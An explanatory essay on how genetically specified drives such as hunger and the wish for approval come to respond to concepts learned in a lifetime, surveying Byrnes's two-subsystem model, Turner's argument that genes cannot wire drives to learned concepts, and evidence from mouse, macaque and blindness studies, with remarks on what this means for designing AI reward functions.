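# How brains attach innate drives to concepts learned within a lifetime

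## What does it mean to attach an innate drive to a learned concept?

Children are born with drives such as hunger and fear, and a little later they want other people's approval, but they have to learn what bakeries, dentists and best friends are. Within a few years their drives respond to these concepts, so that they want to go to the bakery, dread the dentist and care what a best friend thinks. Neuroscientists, psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to explain how a drive built by genes can come to respond to a concept that can only be learned from experience, but they have not agreed on an answer.

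Steven Byrnes gives an example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022). An acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid, and it stings. The same remark in a language you do not speak would leave you unmoved. To feel the sting, you have to know who Rita is, something about politics, and how a polite sentence can carry an insult. You learned all of this during your life, but the sting also depends on a wish to be well thought of, which seems to be innate.

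### Terms

An innate drive is a disposition, specified by genes, to seek, avoid or otherwise react to something. Hunger is a clear example. Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, that seems to respond to under-nourishment by producing the feeling of hunger, rewarding the animal for getting food, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

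The drive in Rita's case is what Byrnes calls the drive to feel liked or admired, especially by people whom one likes or admires. His reasons for thinking it innate are informal. Small children crave admiration even when it brings them nothing. Byrnes himself would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than to learn the same of an obscure official, even if the official could do more for him. The craving also varies a good deal from person to person, as sensitivity to pain does, and appears to be almost absent in some psychopaths, whereas practically everyone learns useful habits such as scratching an itch with their fingernails. These observations fit an innate drive, but they do not rule out a habit of seeking approval that forms early and persists after it stops being useful. The 2022 version of Byrnes's essay used envy as the example, but he replaced it in July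 2024 because he had come to suspect that envy is a side effect of non-social drives.

A learned concept is a pattern of brain activity, formed by experience, that stands for a thing or a situation, such as "Rita", "sarcasm" or "the dentist's waiting room". The world-model is the whole web of these concepts, which the brain uses to predict and imagine. In *Valence series: Introduction* (2023), Byrnes illustrates it with a toy ball. If you expect the ball to bounce and it doesn't, you will not expect it to bounce next time, and if you want a bouncy ball, you will buy a different one.

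A primary reward is a reward signal that innate circuitry produces, as when a hungry person tastes something sweet. The signal can also be negative, as when you stub a toe. Much of what feels good or bad in daily life happens before any such event, because the brain has learned to predict it. A learned predictor is a circuit that experience has trained to predict an innate signal from the concepts currently active. For example, your mouth waters while you are still cutting a lemon. When the juice reaches your tongue, the innate reaction to the taste provides the ground-truth signal, which corrects any error in the prediction. Byrnes calls these predictors "thought assessors" and supposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting a different reaction, such as goosebumps, tears or flight.

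Valence is the brain's ongoing assessment of whether the current thought or plan is good or bad. If the thought of opening the window has positive valence, it persists and you probably get up and open the window. If its valence is negative, another thought replaces it. Valence differs from pleasure. Climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater is no fun, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" can still have positive valence when you are cold. Valence also belongs to thoughts rather than activities, which is how Byrnes explains mixed feelings. "I will keep my New Year's resolution" and "I will go to that cold, smelly gym" describe the same trip, but only the first thought has positive valence and motivates you to go.

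### Three processes in one phrase

A statement like "people evolved to care about their reputation" covers three separate processes, and it is easy to mistake an explanation of one for an explanation of all three.

On Byrnes's account, the brain forms concepts mostly through prediction. It keeps guessing what it will see and hear next, corrects itself when a guess is wrong, and gradually stores patterns in what it senses, then patterns among those patterns. After enough meetings with Rita, one of these patterns amounts to a concept of her. Drives have some influence, since they affect what people pay attention to, but the corrections come from what the brain senses next, not from reward. Somebody who cared nothing for Rita's opinion could still recognise her at a party and know when she was being sarcastic.

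How a drive comes to respond to a concept, once the concept exists, is a different and harder problem. Byrnes treats it as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how the symbols in a thinking system connect to the things they stand for. The question here is narrower. Some pattern of firing in your brain stands for "Rita thinks I am stupid", but nothing labels it as such. The innate circuit that produces the sting must somehow react to this pattern and not to the one for "Rita thinks it will rain".

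Byrnes considers two quick answers and finds both incomplete. The first is that genes wire the relevant neurons to the relevant circuit. But which neurons come to represent Rita depends on what happens in a particular life, so this answer still requires an explanation of how genes could pick them out. The second is that a learning process finds the connection. This may well be true, but a learned predictor needs a ground-truth signal, and the source of that signal still has to be explained. For food the source is fairly clear, because innate circuitry can use taste to detect whether the mouthful was good. For Rita's remark it is not clear at all, because nobody has hit you or taken your food, and the body has no sense organ for contempt. Any theory of how the approval drive works therefore needs a signal that innate circuitry can detect and that tends to be present when other people think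 well or badly of you.

Byrnes concedes that there might be no such thing, and that he would then have to abandon his starting assumption that the brain learns its concepts from scratch. He does not expect this, but in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) he lists several groups who would probably reject the assumption anyway, among them evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker.

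Even a full account of the sting would not explain how a response becomes a goal. The sting may last a few seconds, but you can spend weeks afterward reading up on the subject before the next dinner, rehearsing a reply, or finding excuses to avoid Rita. Reactions do not always lead to such projects. A slamming door can startle you without leading you to plan anything. For the remark to produce a goal, the thought of a future in which Rita thinks better of you must have positive valence now, when nothing rewarding is happening. Some of that valence must also reach the tedious steps toward that future, just as the prospect of the sweater makes the stairs worth climbing.

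### History of the question

Computer scientists approached the problem by asking where an artificial learner's rewards should come from. David Ackley and Michael Littman's 1991 paper *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* described simulated creatures that each inherited two small neural networks. One network scored the creature's situation as good or bad and stayed fixed for life. The other chose the creature's actions and learned from changes in the score. Evolution thus shaped the standard by which each creature learned from its own experience.

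*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) turns this idea into a general definition. The definition uses a learning agent, a range of environments it might live in, and a measure of fitness, F(h), that assigns a number to any complete life history h. Each candidate reward function r leads the agent to learn different behaviour and so to have a different history. The optimal reward function is the r that gives the highest average F(h) across the environments, whether or not r resembles fitness.

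Singh and colleagues' "hungry-thirsty" experiment shows how much a useful reward can differ from fitness. An agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from one life to the next. It gains a point of fitness for every time step on which it is not hungry. Water earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many did better than any reward based on fitness alone, and all of these penalized being hungry and thirsty more than being only hungry. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because reward functions that made relief from thirst too attractive kept the agent well watered but lowered its fitness.

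The experiment is also a simple model of the division of labour between genes and experience. All the environments contain food and water, so a reward function selected over many lives can penalise thirst. The position of the water changes from life to life, so each agent has to learn it, and Singh and colleagues describe how places that predict a primary reward become rewarding in their own right. In this respect, the water's corner is like Rita. But the programmers gave the reward function direct access to two ready-made variables, "hungry" and "thirsty". No such variable exists for "Rita thinks I am stupid", so the experiment does not address the grounding problem.

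The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed that problem more directly in *Superintelligence* (2014). He observed that many people greatly value the well-being of someone they love, although DNA encodes neither the concept of a person nor that of well-being. People learn both concepts as they grow up, so some innate mechanism must cause values to form around these concepts and not around others learned in the same years, such as that of a corkscrew. Bostrom called this process "associative value accretion". He doubted that engineers could copy it to give a machine its values, because the human mechanism is poorly understood and may depend closely on the details of the human brain.

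Two years later, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording made a more specific proposal from neuroscience. They argued in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain trains itself with many different cost functions, or measures of error that a learning system works to reduce, and that these differ between brain regions and change during development. Marblestone returned to the idea in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, using an example much like Byrnes's. A researcher feels shame after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, although the innate circuitry behind the feeling has no representation of "scientist" or "professional acquaintance". Marblestone writes that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated, but that research on mice, songbirds and fruit flies supports parts of it.

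Byrnes set out that theory in a series of fifteen posts, most of them published between February and May 2022. In July 2022 Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, published *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, which argues that genes cannot directly detect what a person is thinking about and likens this to the problem facing an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Turner and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student, then developed "shard theory", an account of how human values grow out of simple rewards. Objections soon followed, including *The heritability of human values*, a critique from behaviour genetics.

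### Why AI researchers argue about it

A system can understand what people value without caring about it. A swindler may know exactly what a victim hopes for, and an AI could in principle understand human well-being very well without that understanding affecting what it pursues. Designers must therefore give an AI the concept and also attach the AI's goals to it. Byrnes is concerned with future AI that learns in roughly the way a brain does. In his 2026 summary, he writes that such a system would need a reward function, that a badly chosen one would leave it indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows what a good one would contain. The question about Rita and the hypothalamus comes up in debates over AI because the brain is the one system known to have solved a problem of this sort. People do come to care about friends, children and causes that they first had to learn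 about.

People draw two different lessons from the example. Some take the brain as proof that an innate drive can be attached to a learned concept. Genes have no advance access to the concepts a person will form, just as engineers have none to the concepts an AI will form. If innate circuitry can still make most people care about particular human beings, then goals can be pointed at learned concepts, and researchers may find out how by studying the brain. Others accept that the brain does something like this but stress how crude the result is. Innate circuitry can respond only to proxy cues, simple features that usually accompany whatever mattered to an animal's ancestors, and a drive may attach to anything that happens to come with the cue. On this view, an engineer who copied the method should expect a machine that cares about something close to the intended target, but could not be sure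 what.

A reply to Turner's essay by the AI researcher Jacob Cannell gives some support to both readings. Cannell argues that evolution has solved the access problem many times through what he calls proxy matching, in which a simple innate circuit roughly picks out the right learned circuit, which then takes over. He adds that imprinting, the process by which a gosling learns whom to follow, fails in just the ways you would expect from such a method. A gosling almost always follows its mother, but one that hatches away from her may follow something else, such as a boot.

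## Which parts of the brain are hardwired, and which learn from scratch?

A theory of why Rita's remark stings needs some circuits that react without learning and others that store what a person has learned. Byrnes assigns these jobs to different parts of the brain in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* and *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, two early posts in his series that he last revised in January 2026.

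Byrnes's Learning Subsystem includes the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), the hippocampus, the amygdala, the striatum and the cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about 10%, and Byrnes puts the whole Learning Subsystem at over 90%. He originally put it at 96%, but in 2024 he removed the thalamus and the pallidum, two deep structures, because he no longer thought they clearly belonged.

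A circuit learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if its output is at first no more helpful to the animal than random output, and becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life. Memory is the easiest example. Recall is valuable, but a newborn has almost nothing to recall. Byrnes thinks the entire Learning Subsystem learns from scratch, including the areas that handle vision and movement.

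On his account, a cortex that learns from scratch is still not a blank slate, because genes supply its learning rules, its large-scale wiring, and the speed at which each region learns at each age. Even a cortex with 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 places would count as learning from scratch. The behaviour it learns also need not come from the environment. A bird could hatch able to judge a good song but unable to sing one, then practise until its singing met that innate standard. We would rightly call the song innate, even though the circuits that produce it learned from scratch.

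Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to the rules in a tax program, such as "attach this form if the company is in Texas". The brain's equivalents include "get goosebumps when cold" and instructions for which muscles to contract in order to vomit. Some of these rules act directly on the body. Others send rewards and corrections to the Learning Subsystem, which is why Byrnes uses the word "steering". He suggests that squirrels and people may have similar learning machinery and still learn very different things, because a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts.

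Both subsystems need information from the senses, so each sense feeds two processors. Signals from the eye go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, which is in the brainstem. Taste has an area in the cortex and another in the brainstem, and smell also appears to have a separate route to the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes argues that the two processors do different work. A learned system can learn to recognise the smell of one particular tree, which no gene could specify, while an innate system can respond to a danger the first time it appears, which may be the only chance the animal gets. He therefore disagrees with the neuroscientist David Linden, who has cited the duplication as an example of clumsy design.

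### Evidence for innate circuits

Hunger provides some of the most detailed evidence. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley, Xu and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments on AGRP neurons, cells in the mouse hypothalamus that become active when hormones indicate a shortage of energy. The researchers gave well-fed mice two flavoured gels with no nutritional value, and used light to switch the cells on while the mice ate one of them. The mice came to like that flavour less. In hungry mice, the researchers used a drug to silence the cells, and the mice came to prefer the flavour they ate during the silencing. Hungry mice also spent more time in a chamber where their cells had been silenced, even though it contained no food.

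These results suggest that the cells produce something unpleasant and that animals learn to favour whatever brings relief. A further experiment tested this by stimulating the cells constantly in eleven well-fed mice, so that eating could not switch off the signal and bring relief. At first these mice pressed a lever for food about as often as eleven hungry mice did. Over 15 sessions their pressing fell almost to the level of well-fed mice without stimulation, although they still ate plenty when food was free.

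The signal does not train every behaviour. Mice never learned to press a lever just to turn the AGRP neurons off. Researchers also disagree about whether the signal is unpleasant or rewarding. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (Chen et al., 2016) reports that when the same neurons were stimulated before food arrived, instead of during the meal, mice came to prefer the food that followed. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* reports that AGRP neurons increase the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in response to food but not to other objects, which could explain such an effect. Hunger may therefore teach through discomfort, by making food more rewarding, or both. In each case, a small group of hypothalamic cells changes what an animal learns to like, including flavours and places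 that could not have been specified in its genes.

The hypothalamus seems to handle the need for company in a similar way. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days. The longer the separation, the more time the mice spent together afterwards, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need even after five days apart. The researchers recorded from the hypothalamus and found one group of cells that was active during isolation and another that was active during reunion. When they stimulated the isolation cells in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. The mice also avoided the chamber where they were stimulated, which suggests that, like loneliness, the activity of these cells is unpleasant.

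Liu and colleagues then asked how a mouse's brain detects that the mouse is alone, and their evidence pointed to touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider behaved at reunion as if they had been fully isolated, and blind mice needed company as much as sighted ones. Isolated mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and after 30 trips through the cloth tunnel they sought less contact with other mice. Contact with the cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation cells. The circuit thus appears to respond largely to gentle touch, a proxy cue that normally comes from another mouse. But the preference for cloth appeared in a strain that is especially sensitive to isolation and not in a less sensitive one, so touch may matter less in some mice than in others.

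For vision, Byrnes's main example is a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects a dark shape expanding in the upper visual field. Such a shape is often a diving bird, and the circuit connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes the superior colliculus as a mostly innate visual system that picks up motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Marblestone also cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if many separate rules had evolved there, although the variety of cell types does not show what the cells do.

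The experiments on hunger and company used adult animals, so they do not by themselves show that the circuits work without learning. According to the review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, adult mice that lose their AGRP neurons starve, but mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally. Some of these neurons' connections do not form until about a week after birth. So "hardwired" has to mean that genes specify a circuit's role, not that the circuit is complete at birth or that nothing else could replace it.

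### Evidence for learning in the cortex

The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is more controversial. Byrnes argues for it partly from cortical uniformity, the idea that all areas of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm. Adults use different areas for sight, speech and planning, but if these areas all run the same algorithm, their different roles must come mostly from each area's inputs and training.

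In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported an experiment on ferrets that tested what happens when a brain area receives the wrong input. Surgery soon after birth had sent signals from the eye into the hearing pathway, in one half of the brain only. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the ferrets learned to go left when the normal half of the brain received a light and right when they heard a sound. The researchers then presented a light to the rewired half. If the ferrets had experienced it as a sound, they should have gone right, but they went left. They could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than normal ferrets can.

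Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that the ferrets used their auditory cortex to detect the light, since they stopped responding to it after the researchers destroyed that area. But they argue that detecting a light requires only a general ability to register signals, which the auditory cortex may always have had, in which case it did not turn into visual cortex. The objection is fair. It weakens the experiment as evidence that basic abilities have to be learned, but it is only weak evidence against cortical uniformity, which also implies that different areas share those abilities.

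Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, tested the role of experience more directly by raising three macaques without letting them see a face. Carers wore welders' masks but played with the monkeys several times a day, and the monkeys could hear and smell others behind a curtain. Monkeys are born without face patches, areas of cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects, and normally develop several over their first five or six months. Brain scans of the three monkeys later showed weak, inconsistent or no face patches. The same monkeys had normal patches for bodies and scenes, and their patches for hands were on average larger than those of four monkeys reared normally.

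The normal patches make it unlikely that general neglect had damaged the monkeys' vision. But as Arcaro and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment cannot show whether experience builds face patches or only maintains them. Whether monkeys are born with a tendency to look at faces is a separate question, on which studies conflict. Other evidence suggests that experience can create specialised areas. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) describes young monkeys that developed areas for written symbols after training. It also describes people who had played Pokémon intensively as children and had areas that responded to its characters, though the characters are too recent for evolution to have prepared the cortex for them.

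*Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports brain scans of people blind from birth as they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. A region that responds to faces in sighted people responded more strongly to faces than to the other objects in the blind participants. This suggests that something other than visual experience helps determine where the face area forms, but it does not rule out learning, because blind people can learn about faces by touch.

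### How sharp is the division?

Arcaro and Livingstone think that innate maps guide where face areas form. In newborn macaques, the visual cortex already contains orderly maps of the visual field, and other areas contain maps of the body. Genes establish the first versions of these maps, and spontaneous activity refines them before birth. Newborns have no face areas. These form later, in the part of the visual map that represents the centre of gaze, where neurons already respond more strongly to small, curved shapes.

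Byrnes can accept maps of this kind as innate wiring. A reader with a background in neuroscience raised a harder case in a comment on his post, saying that neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals that have never seen anything. Byrnes allows that learning may begin in the womb, perhaps from waves of activity in the retina. This could explain the finding, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to test on newborns. The reader asked when in development a brain should count as "initialised", which has no obvious answer. At least for early vision, the claim that the cortex begins no better than chance looks doubtful.

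Byrnes has another argument for a random start. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it could hardly specify every connection. If the fine wiring is random, later circuits can use the mixture only by learning what each combination means. The reader accepted this argument for the cerebellum but not for the cortex, where connections between layers follow more specific patterns.

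The Steering Subsystem does change with experience. Byrnes gives the example of a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. Repeated salt shortage permanently raises a rat's appetite for salt, and the superior colliculus can realign its maps of sight and sound when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes argues that such circuits adjust only a few settings, perhaps just one, whereas the cortex may adjust billions. The circuit that tracks fights won, for example, cannot learn to represent a bakery. He concedes that intermediate cases could exist, so the difference is one of degree, though a very large one.

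Readers may also suspect that the scheme is a new version of the "reptilian brain". In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that the brain evolved in three successive layers: a reptilian core, an emotional limbic system and a rational neocortex. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, point out that neurobiologists discredited this history long ago, although psychology textbooks still repeat it. For example, MacLean assigned the basal ganglia to the reptilian core, but they already existed in the earliest jawed fish (*Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, Scientific American).

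Byrnes agrees that MacLean was wrong and admits that his own model resembles MacLean's. But he divides the brain by how circuits acquire their function, not by when they evolved, so his argument does not depend on MacLean's false history. He thinks that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, and that fruit flies have counterparts too. MacLean also grouped the hypothalamus with the amygdala and hippocampus, whereas Byrnes separates it from them and places most of the basal ganglia in his Learning Subsystem.

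### What the later explanations need

Explaining how drives attach to concepts requires only part of this hypothesis. Some innate circuits must detect a cue and send a signal that other circuits learn from, but the 90% figure need not be right, and the cortex need not be uniform or start out random. The research on hunger shows such a signal in mice, and the research on company shows how simple the cue can be, but neither shows that people have a comparable circuit for approval.

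The explanations also assume that genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a concept. This is hard to dispute for Rita or a bakery, but less certain for very general concepts. If the cortex contains innate modules, as evolutionary psychologists such as Pinker argue, one of them might supply a basic concept of a person or a rival. Genes could then attach a drive to that concept, and the brain would only have to learn the particular people. The macaques raised without faces are evidence against an innate face area, but a monkey could lack a face area and still have some concept of another monkey.

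## Why can't genes wire a drive directly to a concept?

Most people fear death, and it is tempting to suppose that genes build a circuit for this fear. Alex Turner's 2022 essay argues that they probably do not, at least if the circuit is supposed to detect thoughts about death. The argument has four steps:

1. People learn concepts such as "death", and the neurons that come to represent a concept depend on how a particular brain develops and what happens to its owner. Genes cannot determine in advance which neurons these will be.
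2. Genes can build a detector only if they can specify where its input comes from.
3. Genes therefore cannot build a detector that fires when a person is thinking about death and stays silent when the person is not.
4. The same applies to "my family", "higher status than me" and most other learned concepts. If people everywhere react to these in similar ways, the explanation must be less direct.

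Turner's other examples include noticing a scam, telling fiction from reality, and recognising that money already spent is gone for good.

The senses do not have this problem. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so genes could connect them to a circuit that detects a cute face and triggers a reward. Turner does not object to innate circuits of this kind. His argument is only about things that a person has to think about and cannot see, hear or feel directly.

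Turner supports the first step mainly by saying that the cortex probably starts out random, although he notes that the conclusion could hold even if it does not. Byrnes makes the case more carefully in a comment on *The heritability of human values*. He accepts that most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps within the same millimetre. But he finds it implausible that genes could make neurons 89,642 and 976,387 represent death in everyone and then wire those two to the hypothalamus. Some cultures might have two concepts of death, and small children have none.

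Byrnes also doubts that people have an innate fear of death. They may instead work out that dying would stop them from getting anything else they want. So death may be a poor example, but the argument does not depend on it.

### Turner's trilemma and his changing estimates

Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the genome overcame the obstacle in a way that AI designers could copy, it did so in a way they could not copy, or it does not directly link drives to most of the concepts people care about. More than one can be true because genes might directly link drives to a few concepts but not to the rest.

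Turner thinks the genome does not specify where most concepts are in the brain, and that this is important for AI. If people come to love their families without a circuit that locates "my family" in the brain, engineers may not need to locate concepts inside an AI either. His collaborator Pope expected that designers could influence what an AI comes to value by similar indirect methods.

Turner first gave a probability of less than 4% that evolution had produced a circuit able to check whether someone is thinking about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes have access to "several interesting mental events" at about 8%. In late August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz in the 1950s. Lorenz had treated chicks' pecking as innate, but earlier research by Kuo had traced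 it to the embryo's movements inside the egg. The example shows why researchers shouldn't stop investigating a behavior once they have called it innate, but it has little bearing on Turner's question because pecking does not require a learned concept.

In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30% because of a new technique for training artificial neural networks. Such a network learns through small corrections to its connections after each example. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how to control which parts of the network receive these corrections. For each example, the programmer assigns weights, usually 1 or 0, to paths through the network. The training procedure multiplies the corrections by these weights, so a 1 lets a correction through and a 0 blocks it. The weights don't change the network's output for that example. The programmer can use them to confine what the network learns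 from one kind of example to one region.

A brain could in principle do something similar if an innate face detector boosted learning in one patch of cortex whenever the detector fired. Much of what a baby learned about people would end up in that patch, and genes could wire the patch to a drive without specifying which neurons would represent which person. Turner says it is unclear whether the genome does anything like this. Even if it does, the drive would be connected to a region rather than a particular concept, and what the region learned would still depend on a cue that innate circuitry can detect.

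### The argument from blindness

Turner also considered a possible objection to his first step. Concepts might form in a predictable arrangement, with detectors for edges in one area, for shapes in the next, and for people at a reliable distance from both. Genes could then wire a drive to the place where "person" usually forms.

Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in their cortex, so their concept of a person should be somewhere else. A circuit that checked the usual place would fail in them, and they would lose whatever concern for others it produces. But blind people do care about others, so Turner infers that the circuit either does not exist or does not matter much.

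The claim that blind people care about others is hardly in doubt. *Social cognition in the blind brain*, a review of brain-imaging research, cites studies in which blind children had difficulty working out what others think and feel, but lacking that skill is different from lacking concern. The claim about location is much weaker than it looked in 2022, and some of the evidence against it was already available then.

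Researchers found the face area in its usual place when they scanned blind people touching 3D-printed faces. MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* reports that the researchers could also predict this location in 15 blind participants from how closely activity there rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain. A computer model trained on these patterns in sighted people accurately predicted the location in blind people, and training on blind people also worked for predicting it in sighted people.

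The blind participants' face area did not prefer curved objects, and it had never received signals from the centre of gaze. Both findings are hard to reconcile with Arcaro and Livingstone's account of where face areas form. Nancy Kanwisher, the study's senior author, suspects that connections present at birth help determine the location. But the participants were adults, so the scans could not show when those connections formed.

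Studies using sound support the same conclusion. In *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017), 14 people blind from birth listened to sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. The researchers could use the blind participants' patterns of brain activity to predict which of these categories sighted people were looking at. The result also held for participants born without eyes. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023), Plaza, Renier and colleagues taught blind people to recognise simple faces that a device had converted into sound. These sound-encoded faces activated the face area on the left side of the brain.

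Turner's argument is about the concept of a person, which is different from a face. The nearest evidence comes from *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2024), in which 21 blind and 22 sighted adults judged how similar pairs of words were in meaning. In both groups, the upper part of the precuneus, a region near the top and back of the brain, was more active for names of animals than for names of places. In the blind group, this area overlapped with one that responds to people in sighted adults. Yet blind participants agreed much less with one another about which birds were alike (an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.44 among the sighted). A concept can evidently be in much the same place in different brains even when its content varies.

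In people born blind, the brain areas used for thinking about other people's thoughts also seem to be in their usual places. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe found a typical network for this kind of reasoning in adults blind from birth, as reported in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases* (2009). In a later review, *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (2012), Bedny and Saxe conclude that blindness changes how the brain represents sensations but leaves its representation of concepts largely unchanged.

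Turner was not entirely wrong about reorganisation, however. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in blind people, the "visual" cortex also becomes active during language, mathematics and tasks that require mental control. It describes two rival accounts. In one, each area keeps its usual task but receives its information through touch or hearing. In the other, young cortex is flexible enough to take on very different tasks, depending on which other areas send it signals.

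The face area may be an example of such flexibility. *Visual experience is necessary for dissociation of responses to faces versus language* (2023), a talk on 11 blind and 15 sighted people, confirmed that touching faces activates this area in blind people. It also reported that the same spots responded to words in blind people but not in sighted people. In *Visual experience is necessary for dissociating face and language processing* (2024), a talk on 12 blind people, the area responded more to speech in the listeners' own language than to foreign speech or laughter. A drive wired to this spot to react to faces would therefore also react to conversation in a blind person.

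Overall, the evidence does not support Turner's claim that blind people's concept of a person is in a radically different place. It barely weakens Byrnes's version, because each measurement in Hauptman and colleagues' scans covered a cube 2.5 millimetres wide, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and Byrnes had already allowed for agreement at about that scale. Genes might be able to connect a drive to a region that is active whenever someone thinks about people, which could help explain a general interest in others. But that connection could not make the drive respond differently to the thought that Rita despises you and the thought that she has a cold.

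### Older signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objects that Turner overlooks the control systems animals had long before they had a cortex. These systems already helped animals regulate their energy, avoid danger and find mates. When the cortex evolved, genes did not have to redefine these goals in terms of learned concepts. They could connect the new tissue to the old systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state.

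On this account, the cortex learns to predict bodily signals along with everything else. If you imagine a dangerous-looking man with a weapon, your heart speeds up because your concept of such a man has become tied to the body's alarm. Genes make the alarm a state to avoid, and the cortex learns which people and places set it off. Kulveit thinks genes can produce a sex drive and love for family fairly easily in this way.

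Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these older systems, but he asked what evidence showed that they give genes access to abstract concepts. He also did not see how bodily signals would make love for family easier to explain.

Kulveit's mechanism is plausible and much like Byrnes's learned predictors. It also fits Turner's conclusion better than Kulveit suggests, because the cortex detects the bodily signal and attaches the concept to it, without the genes ever locating the concept. The objection does show that genes can use more than sights and sounds, since bodily states such as hunger, alarm and arousal already reflect a good deal of processing. But something must trigger the bodily state, and it is still unclear what does so for a remark like Rita's.

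### What counts as direct?

Ngo complained that one person's "roundabout method" might be another person's "direct specification", so he could not tell whether he disagreed with Turner's claim or only his wording. Turner referred him to the essay's test: whether genes can build a circuit that fires only when a person is thinking about death. When another reader asked what "directly specified" meant, Turner gave the example of neurons that detect edges. Nearly everyone develops them, but in Turner's view this is because genes specify a learning process that reliably produces them from ordinary visual input. Genes would directly specify an edge detector if they laid down its wiring themselves.

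The reader who had asked still thought the idea was ill-defined and suggested measuring influence instead. Let g be a person's genes, e the environment, and h(g, e) some feature of the resulting brain, such as how strongly the person seeks power. We can ask whether h depends more on g or on e. That question is clear, and twin studies address something close to it, but it differs from Turner's because genes could strongly influence the desire for power without building any circuit that detects thoughts about power. They could do so by changing how rewarding it feels to win. Turner and Pope care about the mechanism because an AI designer would have to copy it.

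The same distinction helps answer an objection from Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who wrote *The heritability of human values*. Miller points out that the genome never "scans" a finished spine or heart to learn how to build one. Genes that happen to build better hearts spread, and he sees no reason why genes for a fear of death should be different. Turner accepts that evolution can favour people who avoid dying, but his claim is about how a brain develops within one lifetime. Genes can guide nerves to the heart because it forms in much the same place in every embryo, whereas a child has no concept of death to connect until they learn one from experience.

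### Is the genome too small?

Another argument is that the genome is too small to specify every synapse, or connection between neurons. Humans have roughly 20,000 to 25,000 genes and about 100 trillion synapses, which is four to five billion synapses per gene. A comment on *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* compares how much information the genome and the synapses hold. The genome's 3.1 billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold about 0.8 gigabytes. If each synapse holds four bits for its strength and four for which nearby cell it connects to, the brain's synapses hold about 100,000 gigabytes. Genes could then supply less than a thousandth of one per cent of this information.

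Genes cannot specify each of the brain's connections or everything an adult comes to like. Byrnes likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and he does not have a gene for each. He guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

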